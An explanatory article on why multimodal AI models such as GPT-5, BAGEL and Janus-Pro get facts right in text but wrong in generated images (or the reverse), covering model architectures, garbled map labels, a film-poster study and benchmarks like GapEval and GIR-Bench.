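# AI models that know something in one modality and get it wrong in another

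## How one system reads, writes and draws

Multimodal AI models take in or produce information in more than one modality, such as text, images or sound. The same model can get a fact right in one modality and wrong in another. The linguistics blog Language Log gives an example in *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025). The writer asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, for the US states with their capitals and areas, and got a perfect list. But on the map GPT-5 drew for the same writer, Florida was labelled "FEORDA" and North Dakota "MOROTA". Such errors have continued since GPT-5. A year later, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) discussed another mislabelled map, which carried the watermark of OpenAI's tools.

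The errors in a map like this could come from missing information, bad lettering, or a failure to use something the system has learned. Telling these causes apart requires knowing roughly which part of the system chose the names and which part drew them.

### How text and pictures get in

A language model works on numbers, so a component called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Each entry in the list has a vector, a long row of values that the network learned in training. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention moves information between positions in the text, then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one,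 appends it to the text and runs again, building the answer one token at a time.

Pictures reach the language model by a different route from text. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this route in a model built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. An image encoder, which is a separate network, turns the picture into a grid of vectors that record what is in it, such as the kinds of object and their visible attributes. The system lays the grid out as a single row, and a small two-layer network called the adaptor converts the row into the format that the language model accepts. The picture and text then form one sequence and go through the same transformer. All modalities pass through this language-model part, which is called the backbone. Sound can enter in the same way, and Wu and colleagues mention an audio encoder as a possible extension.

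A typed question and a photograph of the same question therefore reach the backbone as different vectors. The architecture does not guarantee that the two will have the same effect. The model has to learn this in training, and may learn it only partly.

### How a picture gets out

Some models generate images the way they generate text, by predicting one token at a time, which is called autoregressive generation. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, a larger successor to Janus with the same architecture. Besides its text vocabulary, the model has a codebook of 16,384 image tokens, each representing the look of a small patch. Its images measure 384 by 384 pixels and each token covers a 16-by-16 square, so a full image takes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. The backbone predicts them in order, each from the prompt and the tokens before it, and a decoder converts the finished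 sequence into pixels.

None of those picture tokens stands for a letter. In text, "Florida" is a token or two, and these already include the spelling. To draw the word in a picture, the model has to form every letter correctly out of dark and light patches.

The choice of tokens also works differently. For a text answer, Janus samples from the predicted probabilities in the ordinary way. For a picture it scores each candidate token twice, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

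score used = score without prompt + 5 × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

A token that scores 2 without the prompt and 3 with it ends up with a score of 7. This makes the picture follow the request more closely. The same backbone can therefore produce words and pictures by different procedures.

The other common method is diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture over many steps. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance that uses this method. In training, the system compresses a real picture and adds noise to the compressed version, and the network learns to recover the picture. To draw something new, the network starts from pure noise and works on all parts of the image together, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Deng and colleagues preferred diffusion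 because drawing token by token gave worse pictures and took longer.

Janus-Pro and BAGEL each use one image encoder for reading and another for drawing. Wu and colleagues explain that a single encoder serving both purposes tends to read badly, because answering a question about a photograph mostly requires recognizing the objects, while drawing one requires texture and exact position. Because the encoders are separate, a drawing by Janus-Pro has to go back in through the reading encoder before the model can answer questions about it in the usual way.

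Training is also one-sided. Janus learns by reducing a penalty on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. When the task is to draw, the penalty covers only the picture tokens, so an example that pairs a film's title with its poster trains the model to draw the poster from the title but does not directly train it to describe the poster in words.

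### Three designs, and what an error means in each

In **a chatbot with a separate image model**, the chat model writes a prompt and the image model draws from it. OpenAI's service for developers appears from the outside to work this way. The chat model, for instance gpt-5.5, automatically rewrites the user's request before the drawing starts, and developers can read the rewritten version. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, they can also skip the chat model and send a prompt directly to some image models.

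When such a system draws a wrong map, it is hard to judge the chat model without reading the prompt. If the prompt correctly listed all fifty names, the image model failed to copy them. If it asked only for "a map with every state labelled", the image model had to supply the names itself, and may never have learned them well. The newsletter Interconnects mentions older systems that drew elephants when the user had asked for none, and notes that the separation between prompt rewriting and the image model made such faults harder to trace.

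Sometimes the language model passes vectors instead of words to the image generator. Deng and colleagues object that information can get lost when there are only a few vectors. Wu and colleagues do not count a language model with an external diffusion model as truly unified, because the language model itself cannot draw. But the line between unified and combined systems is not sharp. According to *G²TR* (2026), InternVL-U adds a specialised drawing component to a finished multimodal language model.

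**A unified model with partly separate weights.** A unified model is a single network trained both to answer in text about images and to produce images. BAGEL is one, but it contains two full sets of transformer weights. Deng and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5, an existing language model, by duplicating all of its trainable weights. The original set processes text and input images, and the copy processes only the compressed image used for drawing. The two sets are connected through self-attention at every layer, which lets the image being generated use information from the prompt. The model has 14 billion weights, of which 7 billion are active for any one token.

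Deng and colleagues based the separation on an experiment with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights. They compared a single shared set of weights, a version that duplicated only the feed-forward part, and a full duplicate. The full duplicate learned best, most clearly at drawing. They took this as a sign that reading and drawing may pull the weights towards different values.

So in BAGEL a fact can be stored in one set of weights while the answer depends on the other. If the text weights hold a state's name, it can reach the map only through attention. Moving a fact the other way is harder. When BAGEL answers a text question with no picture in the conversation, the drawing weights do not run, so any visual detail that only they have learned cannot enter the answer. Having the model write before it draws can help a fact reach the picture. When asked to surround a statue with the national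 flower of the country that invented sushi, BAGEL first wrote a plan that named cherry blossoms, then worked from the plan.

Janus-Pro uses one transformer backbone, with the same weights, to read, write and draw. If it draws a thing correctly but describes it wrongly, separate stores of knowledge inside the backbone cannot explain the mismatch. Either the text question failed to bring out knowledge that the drawing request brought out, or the error arose in the encoders, adaptors or output layers, which are still separate. These outer parts can do a good deal by themselves. When Chen and colleagues trained only the adaptors and the image output layer, keeping the language model fixed, the system could already draw reasonable images from category names.

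How a model draws is a separate design choice from how much its reading and drawing share. Chameleon and OmniDiffusion each use one full backbone for both tasks, but Chameleon draws token by token and OmniDiffusion uses a form of diffusion. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, rank four unified models by how closely they couple reading and drawing: Chameleon and OmniDiffusion at the top, then Janus-Pro, then BAGEL. New training on one task disturbs the other less in models with looser coupling.

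For most commercial systems, nobody outside the company can say which design applies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) placed image generation "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, and OpenAI (2025) called it autoregressive, in contrast to the earlier diffusion model DALL·E. A sample picture that OpenAI published with the release shows a whiteboard on which tokens pass through a transformer and then through diffusion to become pixels. The picture suggests a hybrid, and Interconnects guessed the same, but it does not establish how the system works.

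OpenAI has disclosed less since then. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons and searches the web before it draws, but leaves out the architecture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also leaves out the architecture, though it refers to an image generation model that receives requests. The separate name does not show how the system is built, because the image model may itself be a unified model with considerable knowledge of its own. People were making 4 billion images a week with these tools by November 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) appeared.

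### Sorting the errors

A model shows cross-modal inconsistency when it answers the same question differently after only the modality of the question or the answer changes. Input inconsistency arises when the question changes form. For example, a model asked to answer in text might solve a typed sum but fail on a photograph of it or a recording of it read aloud. Output inconsistency arises when the answer changes form, as with the list and the map.

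In output inconsistency, a model can be right in text and wrong in the picture, as with the US states, or right in the picture and wrong in text. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-5 could reproduce famous film posters almost perfectly from memory but then describe the same posters with invented characters. They named this modal aphasia, after the loss of language in humans.

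For any one fact, then, there are four possible results:

| | Picture right | Picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | Right in both | Right only in text (the US states) |
| **Text wrong** | Right only in the picture (the film posters) | Wrong in both |

Filling in this table requires results for each fact, because average scores don't show how often a model gets the same fact right in one modality and wrong in the other. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 facts right in text and 70 right in pictures. If they are the same 70 facts, the model is perfectly consistent. But it could also get 40 right in both, 30 only in text and 30 only in pictures, which would make it inconsistent on 60 facts.

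The cell "right only in text", one of the two mixed cells, includes both access failures and rendering errors. An access failure is an error on a fact that the model gets right when asked, or allowed to answer, in another way. A rendering error is one made in producing the picture when the intended content was right. "FEORDA" looks like a rendering error, but "NESK AMENSI", which appeared on the same map where West Virginia should have been, is harder to classify. Chance also affects the results, because these models sample their outputs and can give two different answers to an identical request, so one list and one map are weak evidence about any single state.

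Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers use it to teach a model facts that cannot have been in its original training data. Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned only the backbone of Janus-Pro and froze every other part, so anything the system learned had to be stored in the language model. Their multiple-choice questions about invented people's faces have a chance level, the score expected from guessing alone, of about 20 percent. If a model draws 100 of these facial attributes correctly but cannot access any of them in text, it will still guess about 20 right, and those 20 will count as "right in both".

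## What has been seen in deployed chatbots

On 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, the technology news site The Register asked it for a map of the USA with each state named. Language Log quotes the results at length. The states had the right shapes and sizes, but only Montana and Kansas had the right names. Oregon was "Onegon", Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia". The Register then asked for a timeline of the US presidency with the names of all presidents. GPT-5 drew only 26 of them, put the years out of order and invented some names, such as "Willian H. Brusen" and "Henbert Bowen".

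The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, tried both requests the next morning. His map, the one with "FEORDA" and "MOROTA", had more correct names than The Register's, although the prompt was identical. The timeline went worse, and GPT-5 added a written note that the picture contained incorrect and fictional names and offered to do better. Liberman gave up after the eighth attempt.

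GPT-5 could have written that note after reading its own picture, or just because it had learned that lettering in generated pictures is often bad. The note doesn't list the presidents, and Liberman reports a text check only for the states. GPT-5 could very probably have listed the presidents too, but the timeline alone doesn't show that. Liberman also didn't ask for either graphic as program code, in which each name would be typed text instead of a drawn shape.

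Some of the errors from that month are hard to explain as lettering mistakes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5 flunks Kindergarten test despite PhD-level promise* mentions that a requested map of France with its 12 most populous cities left out Paris. Bad lettering might turn Paris into "Pabis", but it would not remove the city. Either the list of cities was wrong before the drawing began, or the drawing step left Paris out.

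### Right and wrong spellings in one conversation

Two weeks later, Liberman found a case where the text and the pictures covered exactly the same names. In Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025), he describes asking GPT-5 for an image to illustrate a presentation on literary studies. GPT-5 included a stack of books and chose the titles itself. As Liberman asked for other changes, the lettering on the spines got stranger, even though he told GPT-5 to restore the original titles.

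When Liberman complained more vividly, GPT-5 listed some of the misspellings in its written reply, including "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison", and gave the correct names, James Joyce and Toni Morrison. It offered to lay clean text over the picture. Liberman accepted, and the next picture had "SMAKESPEARE" and "TONI MOEKISON". He then asked for a version with a woman in place of the man, without mentioning the spelling, and the names on the books were correct.

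This is better evidence than the map because GPT-5 had just written these names correctly in the same conversation, so the mistakes on the spines are rendering errors. The last picture shows that the system could letter the names correctly, but not reliably. The case doesn't show at which step in producing the picture the names went wrong. GPT-5's reply referred to a separate "generator" that it could instruct, but a chatbot's description of how it is built is weak evidence of how it works.

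### Labels that point to the wrong place

In other pictures the labels were real words but pointed to the wrong parts. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-5 to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. The possum looked reasonable, but four of the five labels were wrong, according to Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025). The nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot. Liberman got similar results when he asked for a cat with four labelled parts and for a hand with the palm, thumb, wrist and pointer finger labelled. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) describes these as good pictures with absurd labels.

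The spelling and placement of labels can fail separately. When Smith asked for the possum again, he typed "posse" by mistake and got a group of men in hats with labelled body parts. Mind Matters (2025) reports that one label read "FAND". After several rounds of correction it read "HAND" but still pointed at a knee.

Smith takes such failures as evidence that language models do not know what words mean. But he did not ask GPT-5 in text where a possum's nose is, and the pictures could have other explanations. One Language Log reader noticed that the words around the possum were in roughly sensible places, and that the lines seemed to run only at multiples of 45 degrees. If so, part of the problem was drawing the lines. Liberman also uploaded an existing image for GPT-5 to label and thought it "did OK", although a reader objected that one label marked an empty spot as a hand. This is only one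 example, but it suggests that GPT-5 was better at finding body parts in a finished picture than at labelling a picture while making it.

How people choose the examples they publish also matters. Smith gave GPT-5 three prompts, two of them text puzzles, and reported all three, so he did not hide any successes. But he had been testing language models for years and was not surprised that these prompts caused trouble. We therefore cannot use his results to estimate how often ordinary requests fail.

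In July 2026, the US State Department showed a map of Africa with labelling errors of this kind at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. The speaker was Jeff Graham, the top US health envoy, according to Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026). *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries* (Hansler, 2026) lists the six countries on the map: Nigeria, Mozambique, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Cameroon. Every label's line led to the wrong place. Nigeria, which has a coast, was in the Sahara, and Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa. Reuters found the watermark of OpenAI's tools on the map. The department said that a team member had hastily changed the slides just before the talk.

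None of these reports mentions a misspelt country, so the mistake was in where the labels were placed. The problem may have begun with the choice of map. Readers of Language Log worked out that the coloured areas looked like drainage basins, each covering the land that drains into a particular river or lake. The one labelled "Uganda" had Lake Victoria in the middle. A map of drainage basins has no national borders, so no country's label could have matched its area exactly. Liberman thought that OpenAI's program had chosen this map, but the staff member could have supplied it.

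The reports do not give the model version, the prompt, or any rewrite of the prompt by the chat model. None of them describes asking the same system in text where Nigeria is. The map is good evidence of what people can get from these tools when nobody checks the result, but it reveals little about what the model knew.

### The same prompts, eight months apart

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, avoided part of the selection problem by keeping a fixed list of requests. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he repeated 17 requests from November 2024 and added a new one. He used ChatGPT-4o both times. It had three attempts at each picture, and Davis described the problem after a wrong attempt.

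In November 2024 ChatGPT failed all three times on 11 of the 17 requests. In July 2025 it failed on four of those 11, and on the new request. The other six still worked, so the change is unlikely to be luck. ChatGPT had failed three times in November to sketch a ladder and label one of the parts that you stand on, but in July it succeeded on the first try. Its wrong pictures were also mostly closer to the request. Between the two tests OpenAI had replaced DALL·E with GPT-4o's own image generation. The improvement suggests that many of the earlier failures came from the image model and not from gaps in the chat model's knowledge.

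The remaining failures included an airplane with eagle's wings, which kept its ordinary wings too, and a bicycle with no wheels, whose chain the AI never drew correctly. Davis said the AI apparently had no idea that a bicycle chain forms a loop. The test doesn't show this, because he had not asked about the chain in text.

One of Davis's requests did produce both a written answer and a picture. He asked for a coffee cup with many holes, objected that the coffee would stream out, and objected again when the second picture had the same fault. ChatGPT replied that such a cup would leak immediately and proposed one with decorative holes in the outer wall and a solid liner inside. Davis told it to go ahead, but the new picture showed no liner.

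The first part of that answer is not very impressive, since Davis had already explained the leak. But ChatGPT came up with the liner without Davis suggesting it, and it was a good solution. ChatGPT included the liner in the text but not in the picture.

### Film posters: right in the picture, wrong in text

All of these errors were in pictures. Aerni and colleagues looked for the reverse, where a model gets the picture right and the text wrong. They expected that this should be easiest to find with images that appear often in the training data but are rarely described there in detail, so they chose nine famous film posters, including those for *The Matrix*, *Inception*, *Back to the Future* and *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*.

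In August 2025 the researchers had ChatGPT-5 draw each poster from memory. In a separate conversation, with no image available, they asked it to describe the same poster accurately and not to mention anything that wasn't on it. They also checked that ChatGPT had not searched the web.

They then had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 grade each drawing and its matching description against the same rubric, a list of requirements for that poster. To build the rubric, Claude first compared each drawing and each description with the original poster and noted which details were right, wrong, missing or invented. All of these details went into the rubric. The Harry Potter rubric, for example, requires Harry to be holding the Sword of Gryffindor. The team ran the whole procedure three times for each poster and checked the results by hand.

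On average the descriptions failed about 45 percent of the requirements and the drawings about 6 percent. The descriptions did worse on every one of the nine posters. Aerni and colleagues sorted the errors into three types and published the counts for one of the grading runs, which add up as follows:

| Type of error | Descriptions | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (a required detail is missing) | 19 | 3 |
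| Minor hallucination (a detail is there but wrong) | 24 | 3 |
| Major hallucination (something invented) | 20 | 0 |
| **All errors, out of 143 requirements** | **63** | **6** |

The Harry Potter description contains both kinds of hallucination. It gave Harry a wand instead of the sword, which is a minor hallucination. It also added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and Fawkes the phoenix, who are not on the poster. In all three runs, inventions of this kind appeared only in text.

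A model could invent any number of details, so the rubric could only forbid those that Claude had already spotted in a drawing or a description. For example, "Snape should not be present" is on the list because a description had included him. The descriptions were therefore almost certain to fail these entries, and they failed 20 of the 21. Aerni and colleagues report this as about 95 percent of anticipated major hallucinations, which readers could easily mistake for the rate at which ChatGPT invents things. Leaving out all 21 entries gives a fairer comparison. The descriptions then fail 43 of 122 requirements (35 percent) and the drawings fail 6 of 122 (5 percent), which is still about seven times as many errors in text.

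Some of the researchers' other choices favoured the drawings. When ChatGPT drew several versions of a poster, they kept the most accurate one, though they write that the versions differed mainly in sharpness and colour. They allowed small changes to faces. They also ignored all lettering except the film's title, because taglines and credits vary between releases. Misspelt credits, the closest thing on a poster to "FEORDA", would therefore not have counted as errors. Omissions are also more natural in a description, because a writer has to choose what to mention, while a poster looks wrong with an empty space where a character should be. But none of this explains why Snape appeared in the description and not in the drawing.

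The result comes from nine well-known images and one product, so it is unclear how far it extends to other systems. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, but left them out because they could not accurately reproduce any of the posters and so could not show a gap between drawing a poster and describing it.

How to interpret the study also depends on how ChatGPT is built, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If ChatGPT used a separate image model, the study compared the memories of two models, and the one trained to produce images would unsurprisingly remember posters better. Aerni and colleagues think that GPT-5 represents images and text in a shared form, mainly because it could edit a picture accurately over several messages. But a separate image model could do this too if it received the earlier picture with each new request.

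A hidden rewrite of the prompt is less of a worry here than with the maps. If the chat model had expanded each film's title into a description like the ones it gave in text, Dumbledore and Snape would probably have appeared in the drawing. They did not, so the drawing's details most likely came from the part of the system that draws, which could be the chat model itself or a separate model. To settle this, the same researchers turned to open models, whose training they could control.

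In September 2025 the researchers tried a simple remedy, repeating the test on ChatGPT with a prompt that told it to visualize the poster before describing it. The descriptions still had far more errors than the drawings, and invented details again appeared only in the text. GPT-5 could not generate an image in the middle of its reasoning, so the prompt gave it no new image to work from.

### Which failures persist in late 2026

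Garbled names have become less common but still appear. In August 2026, parents in Louisville, Kentucky, received a school agenda with a map that labeled Kentucky "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis". Nobody has established which tool made it. Novak (2026), in *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use to Make Such a Ridiculous*, tried the same kind of request on four chatbots on 18 August. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude produced accurate US maps, though Claude abbreviated the state names. Their periodic tables also looked accurate. Google's Gemini, which used the Nano Banana image model, put a state called "Nontana" next to Montana.

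A year after the "Onegon" map, ChatGPT could pass the test that GPT-5 had failed, but one of its main competitors could not. Novak does not report how many maps each chatbot drew, and if it was only one each, the ranking could change if the test were repeated. He also suggests that the school may have used pictures from an image generator of a year or so earlier, when such mistakes were much more common. The same could be true of other bad maps that surface in 2026.

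An image generator can render text well and still get the content wrong. In Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine*, ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, made an accurate mahjong cheat sheet. But when the reporter asked for a mock newspaper based on the latest Axios headlines, it first used old articles. The misplaced countries on the State Department's map are the same kind of error, and they show that at least some version of OpenAI's tools was still making placement errors in July 2026.

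OpenAI has since released two more image models, Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 in November. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that Images 2.5 follows editing instructions more reliably over several turns, the kind of editing in which Liberman's book spines and Davis's coffee cup went wrong. Novak ran his test before either model came out, so his accurate map is evidence about their predecessor. The poster result is older still, from ChatGPT as it was in August and September 2025, and a newer version could be better at describing posters, drawing them or both.

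## Tests that ask for the same answer in words and in a picture

The poster study was small, and most of the other chatbot reports had no matching question in text. To find out how common the mismatch is, researchers have to ask a model many questions twice, once for a written answer and once for a picture, and compare each pair of answers. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark for this comparison. A model can answer each of its 646 questions in text or as an image.

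### How GapEval works

Every question has two prompts that are meant to ask for the same thing. In one example, the text prompt asks which animal researchers commonly use to study cancer because of its genetic similarity to humans. The drawing prompt asks for an image of that animal, again without naming it. The right answer to both is a mouse.

This question belongs to the world knowledge category, which covers animals, plants, landmarks, instruments, literature and culture. In the numerical perception category, the model is given a picture of two kinds of object, such as three ducks and two birds, and has to swap the numbers. It can write "two ducks and three birds" or draw them. In the instruction following category, the model has to describe or draw how a picture would look after a change, such as removing a fruit knife from a cutting board. The reasoning category includes physics, logic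 puzzles, diagrams of algorithms and exam questions.

The researchers ran every question ten times in each modality. GPT-5-mini graded each answer as right or wrong by comparing it to a reference answer. On a sample of 200, its grades matched human grades 92 percent of the time.

The two prompts are not always equally hard. One reasoning question involves a U-shaped tube of water and a wind that lowers the air pressure over its right side. For the text prompt, the model has to work out what happens to the water level. The drawing prompt includes the answer, that the water rises on the right, so a model could draw it correctly without understanding the physics.

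### What the models got right

The table shows the results for four of the systems. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the system got right in text, in the picture and in both.

| System | World knowledge | Numerical perception | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 / 58.5 / 52.2 | 17.0 / 8.4 / 2.4 | 59.2 / 75.7 / 46.4 | 35.7 / 5.4 / 2.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 / 92.7 / 87.8 | 10.6 / 3.6 / 1.0 | 62.1 / 46.6 / 28.5 | 36.8 / 1.4 / 1.1 |
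| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 / 62.6 / 59.2 | 19.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 / 64.9 | 61.3 / 30.5 / 12.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 / 68.0 / 66.7 | 25.0 / 10.0 / 7.0 | 95.7 / 90.4 / 86.2 | 73.0 / 56.1 / 51.0 |

UniWorld-V1 is an open system that joins a language model to a diffusion model. The last two systems are commercial products from Google and OpenAI.

The GPT-Image-1 row probably combines two models, so it is poor evidence about what happens inside a single network. Wang and colleagues say in a caption to some sample answers that the "GPT" text came from GPT-5-mini and the images from GPT-Image-1. The text scores in this row differ slightly from those listed for GPT-5-mini alone (95.9 against 97.3 percent on world knowledge), so they may come from another run or another text model.

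Text scores are usually higher, but BAGEL and Gemini did better at drawing an edited picture than at describing one. One of the wrong descriptions of the cutting board listed what was in the original picture, including the knife.

All the numerical scores are low. Even GPT-5, which answered only in text, scored only 24 percent. To swap the numbers of ducks and birds, a model first has to count them in the picture it was given, and a miscount makes both the written and the drawn answer wrong. This category therefore reveals less than the others about differences between writing and drawing.

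At least one number in the published results is wrong. For UniPic2, another open model, the table gives 3.93 percent of reasoning questions right in images and 7.86 percent right in both text and images. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but it is exactly twice as large, which suggests a calculation error. For the four systems above, the second figure is never larger than the first.

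### The gap score

Wang and colleagues also condense each system's results into a gap score from 0 to 100, where a lower score is supposed to mean that text and pictures agree better. They base it on item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate test takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions.

Each system gets two abilities, θ_text and θ_image. Each modality gets a difficulty, β_text or β_image. The chance of a right answer in a modality is then

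P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of a right answer is 50 percent if ability equals difficulty and 73 percent if ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the values that best fit the counts of right and wrong answers, with a penalty for abilities far from μ, the average across all the systems. The search also estimates μ and Σ, which describes how much the systems vary around this average and how strongly their text and image abilities are correlated.

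The gap depends on the difference between the two abilities:

Δθ = θ_text − θ_image

G = |Δθ| / (1 + |Δθ|)

G is 0 when the abilities are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the last step, the researchers adjust G using the share of questions that the system got right in both modalities, s, and the share it got wrong in both, f. They write this step with logarithms, but it amounts to replacing |Δθ| in the formula for G with

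|Δθ| × e^(2(f − s))

The gap score is the result multiplied by 100. BAGEL scores 71.5 overall, UniWorld-V1 63.5, Gemini 62.9 and GPT-Image-1 50.6. When the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as the grader instead, the new scores correlated at 0.97 with the originals.

The adjustment makes the gap score hard to interpret because it raises the score of a system that fails in both modalities. BAGEL scores 84.9 on numerical perception and 56.7 on world knowledge, but its text and picture accuracies differ by only 9 points on numerical perception and by 30 on world knowledge. Undoing the adjustment with the published formula gives about 56 for numerical perception and 77 for world knowledge, so the adjustment reversed their order.

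The researchers chose item response theory so that hard questions would not distort the comparison, but their formula has one difficulty per modality and none for individual questions, so it can't account for differences in difficulty between questions. The equations also don't fix a zero point. Adding 1 to every system's text ability, to the average text ability and to the text difficulty would leave every predicted probability the same but change every Δθ. Unless the researchers' code fixes one of these values, the score partly depends on where the search for the best-fitting values started.

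For these reasons the percentages in the table are a better guide to the size of the mismatch than the gap score.

### Does a right answer in text predict a right picture?

BAGEL's world knowledge results fill in all four cells of the table from the first section:

| | Picture right | Picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 52.2% | 35.9% |
| **Text wrong** | 6.3% | 5.6% |

BAGEL answered 88.17 percent of these questions correctly in text and 58.50 percent in pictures. It was right in both on 52.24 percent and in only one on about 42 percent, mostly in text. If success in text were unrelated to success in pictures, BAGEL would be right in both on 0.8817 × 0.5850 = 51.6 percent of questions. GapEval has about 160 questions per category on average, so the difference between the expected and actual figures is about one question.

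BAGEL's picture was right 59 percent of the time when its text answer was right and 53 percent of the time when its text answer was wrong, so a correct text answer barely predicted a correct picture.

This calculation from the published table does not prove that BAGEL keeps separate stores of knowledge for writing and drawing. BAGEL got so few text answers wrong that the 53 percent is based on roughly 20 questions. With these accuracies, the share right in both could only have been between 46.7 and 58.5 percent, which leaves little room for a strong relationship to show up. A model with a single store of knowledge would produce the same pattern if it knew every answer but drew four animals in ten badly, for reasons unrelated to how well it knew them. Grading mistakes would also make any real relationship harder to detect.

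This kind of calculation reveals little about shared knowledge, as the other systems show. Gemini's world knowledge results are almost exactly what independence would predict, with 59.17 percent expected and 59.18 percent observed. But in the GPT-Image-1 row for reasoning, text and picture results are strongly related. The picture was right for 70 percent of the questions answered correctly in text and 19 percent of the others. If this row does combine two models, shared weights can't explain the relationship. The more likely explanation is that some questions are easier than others for any model.

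Gemini's reasoning results are odder, because it drew the right picture more often for questions it got wrong in text (46 percent) than for those it got right (21 percent). Prompts like the one about the U-shaped tube might explain this, because they make the drawing easier without making the text answer easier. The mix of physics drawings and exam questions in this category could have a similar effect.

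### Naming a thing and only implying it

GapEval's drawing prompts for world knowledge avoid naming the thing to be drawn. If the picture is wrong, the model may be unable to draw the thing, or it may have failed to work out what to draw. In *GIR-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They collected 300 animals, plants and places and used two prompts to ask for a picture of each. One prompt gave the name ("a photo of" followed by the name), and the other implied it through a description that GPT-4o wrote and people checked.

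The description of the Charging Bull in New York mentions the sculptor Arturo Di Modica, the 1987 stock market crash and the nearby stock exchange, but not the statue's name. Qwen-Image, an open image model, drew the bull when the prompt named it but not when given only this description.

The researchers scored each picture by its similarity to real photographs of the same thing, using DINOv3, a network that turns pictures into vectors. All the models they compared scored lower when the prompt only implied the thing than when it named it, often by a lot, so the problem can't just be that they were unable to draw these things.

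The models may not have solved the riddle, though. Li and colleagues argue that lack of knowledge was not the main problem because the models recognized the same things in photographs. BAGEL got 94 percent of these questions right and Janus-Pro 87 percent. But a model that recognizes the bull in a photograph may not know who made it. A better check would be to give the model the same description and ask for the name in text.

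The recognition scores also can't be compared directly with the drawing scores. BAGEL's 0.937 for recognition is the share of answers it got right, while its 0.295 for drawing measures how similar its pictures are to photographs. Even an excellent drawing of a lion will differ from the photographs, so the difference of 0.64 doesn't measure how much worse BAGEL is at drawing than at recognition.

GIR-Bench raises doubt about one of GapEval's results. In GapEval, UniWorld-V1 drew 93 percent of the world knowledge answers correctly, far ahead of BAGEL and GPT-Image-1. In GIR-Bench it scored 0.302, about the same as BAGEL and less than half of GPT-Image-1's 0.689. The tests use different questions and scoring but cover similar subjects, so it is hard to see why UniWorld-V1 would do much better than GPT-Image-1 on one and much worse on the other. UniWorld-V1's small gap on world knowledge needs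 a second test before anyone relies on it.

The clearest case in GIR-Bench is a single example in which the prompt described Martin Luther King's phrase "I Have a Dream" without quoting it. BAGEL identified the phrase while reasoning in text and wrote a new prompt that contained it, but the picture it then made did not show the phrase. When the researchers gave BAGEL that new prompt as a fresh request, the phrase appeared. BAGEL had identified the phrase and could render it in a picture, so this looks like an access failure.

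Across the whole test, reasoning in text first helped BAGEL with some drawings but not others. In one task, the prompt gives the number of animals and legs, and the model has to work out what to draw. For instance, if there are four animals, all ducks or dogs, with ten legs in total, it should draw three ducks and one dog. Reasoning first raised BAGEL's score on these prompts from about 6 to 25 percent, but lowered its score on prompts that implied a phrase from 16 to 12 percent. The benefit was clearer on a different benchmark, *RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025), where BAGEL's score rose from 32.7 to 47.7 percent when it solved each problem in text and then drew from its own answer.

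Li and colleagues suggest that information is lost because many systems pass it from the language model to the image generator through a narrow connection, and they name BAGEL as an example. But BAGEL doesn't have this narrow connection, since its text and drawing weights are linked at every layer. The explanation may fit other systems, but it doesn't account for BAGEL's failures.

### Are the same things hard to read and hard to draw?

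Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *AMVICC*, compared kinds of mistakes instead of individual answers. They took 300 two-option questions about pairs of similar photographs from an older benchmark and wrote matching prompts for image generators. A question about which way a dog is looking, for example, became a prompt for a dog in grass looking to the right. Eleven models answered the questions, and three image generators drew the pictures. GPT-4 graded the written answers, and people graded the pictures.

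Counting was hard both for the models that read pictures, which got 75 percent of the questions right on average, and for the generators, which got 64 percent of the prompts right. Both also had trouble with position and orientation. Lettering was the main exception, with the reading models scoring 82 percent and the generators 64 percent, which is consistent with the garbled state names on GPT-5's maps.

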